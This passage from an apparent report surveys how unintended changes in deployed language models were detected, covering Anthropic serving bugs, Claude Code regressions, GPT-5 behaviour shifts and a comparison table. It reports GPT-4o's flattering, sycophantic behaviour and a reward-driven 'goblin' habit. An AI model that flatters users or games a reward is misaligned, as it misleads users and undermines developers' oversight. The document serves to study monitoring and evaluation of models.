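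OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could block a launch, even if the only evidence is a qualitative judgment and the A/B results look good. It planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it now intends to announce even small changes, along with their known limitations.

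### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that had nothing to do with training. A comparison of saved checkpoints would have found nothing, because the bugs were in the software that ran them. They overlapped in August and early September 2025:

- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
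- **Stray characters.** From August 25, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- **Token selection.** Anthropic's servers used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this. Engineers removed the workaround in late August, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem.

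Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. Anthropic could not distinguish the early reports from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become frequent and persistent. Complaints spiked on August 29, but nobody immediately connected the spike with that day's routing change.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed. The evaluations were noisy. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the combination looked like random degradation. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. In addition, the bugs affected users unevenly, which averages obscured. During the routing fault, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message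 misrouted, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

Each bug needs a different check. Counting characters from unexpected scripts would probably have exposed the second bug quickly, because they should almost never appear in answers to English prompts. Anthropic has since added such a test to its deployment process.

The routing fault was much harder to detect with a general test on text. MMD² is about 15,600 times smaller when a fault affects 0.8% of responses than when it affects all of them, and 39 times smaller when it affects 16%. Comparing logs, as Gou and Lu did with their simulated robots, would likely have worked better, because a short request arriving at a long-input server is an error whatever the answer looks like.

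For the third bug, engineers could have rerun requests with an exact selection method and compared the tokens. But this check might have missed the bug on an idle test server, because the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes. Its appearance also depended on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic says it has developed evaluations that separate working from broken implementations more reliably. It planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating user reports.

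### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints about Claude returned the next year. Nolan (2026) covered them on April 14 in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the complaints to three changes to Claude Code and related products. The API was not affected.

The first was a deliberate change. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but it considered the shorter delays worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. A better detector would not have helped, because Anthropic had seen the decline and misjudged how much users would mind.

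The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to discard Claude's older reasoning once. Instead, it discarded older reasoning at every later turn, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier choices and began to repeat itself. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the software displayed Claude's reasoning. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external builds. Finding the cause took more than a week.

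Like a backdoor's trigger, an idle hour never appears in a test suite of fresh conversations. Replaying real prompts one at a time would not have caught the failure either. A simpler signal, the number of cache misses per session, might have caught it, because it would probably have jumped soon after the release. Every request that dropped old reasoning also made the servers reprocess text they would normally have kept in a cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

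The third change was a line added to the system prompt on April 16 to make Claude less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points from a success rate of 50%, an unpaired comparison would need about 4,350 attempts with each prompt for 80% power, so an evaluation with a few hundred tasks would usually miss the drop.

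Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, roll out risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. It also tested its automated reviewer retrospectively on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### One API name, two behaviors

Outside researchers found one large change by measuring a model's behavior twice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. It builds on SpiralBench, a benchmark in which one model plays the user for 20 turns and another grades the tested model's replies. The grader checks each reply for helpful behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and harmful ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

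The benchmark's original results for gpt-5-chat-latest, the API name for the version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT, were from mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues reran 14 of the opening prompts under the same name in early October. Harmful behaviors had outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but the helpful ones were ahead in October.

GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a change in the test procedure probably didn't cause the reversal. The exact size of the reversal is less certain, partly because the comparison with August relies on GPT-5's grades alone. Kirgis and colleagues describe the October balance as about as lopsided as August's in the other direction, but by their human graders' scores, helpful behaviors were only 2.6 times as strong as harmful ones. The two human graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 between their scores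 for single behaviors. Kaplan objects that this study and similar ones lack an estimate of the smallest change they could detect. A second run in the same week would have served as a null test, although chance seems unlikely to explain a shift this large.

OpenAI's documentation says that this API name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so some change was to be expected. The Decoder reports that OpenAI strengthened GPT-5's safeguards in October, which may have caused the change if the new version was already running when the researchers tested it. Other companies also replace models without changing the API name. Wu and colleagues note that Xiaomi did so in September 2026, when it swapped MiMo-V2.6-Pro for a less repetitive version three days after release.

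A monitor that checks first tokens every hour could probably have shown when the switch happened, if the endpoint supported it, but not that the model now treated delusional users better.

Another weakness of testing only through the API is that the model may behave quite differently in the product people use. GPT-4o scored 12.7 per turn for harmful behaviors through the API but 7.4 on the ChatGPT website, where it also suggested outside help about 40 times as often. In the Claude Code episode, the product had problems but the API did not.

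### Did counting find the problem or confirm it?

| Fault | Who noticed first | Time from release to fix | What measurement contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Users and a researcher | About 4 months, until Nerdy ended | Showed the rise, later found the source |
| GPT-4o flattery | Expert testers, then users | 4 days | Favored the release |
| Misrouted requests | Users | 30 days | Sized the fault afterward |
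| Claude Code memory bug | Users | 15 days | Initially failed to reproduce it |
| Claude Code prompt | Users | 4 days | Found the 3% drop after complaints |
| ChatGPT-5 reversal | Researchers | Not applicable | Found the change |

The goblin count partly discovered a failure and partly confirmed a suspicion. Users of GPT-5.1 had complained that it was overfamiliar, and the count revealed a separate habit that one researcher happened to suspect. Counting was most useful later, when it helped trace the habit first to one personality and then to one reward, neither of which could have been identified by reading complaints. In the GPT-4o case, the existing metrics were harmful because they outweighed the testers' doubts. Automatic checks also missed the flipped sign in 2019.

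These cases cannot give a detection rate, because companies tend to publish a postmortem when customers have already noticed a problem. When a length graph or a refusal count leads a company to hold back a bad checkpoint, the public seldom hears about it, though a technical report such as *Ring-Zero* occasionally mentions one. The published record therefore probably makes the checks look worse than they are. It also leaves out any faults that the checks missed and users never noticed.

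Users may seem better at detecting changes than they are. Anthropic says in both of its postmortems that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Complaints that turn out to have no cause rarely lead to a postmortem, so nobody outside the companies can say how often users raise false alarms.
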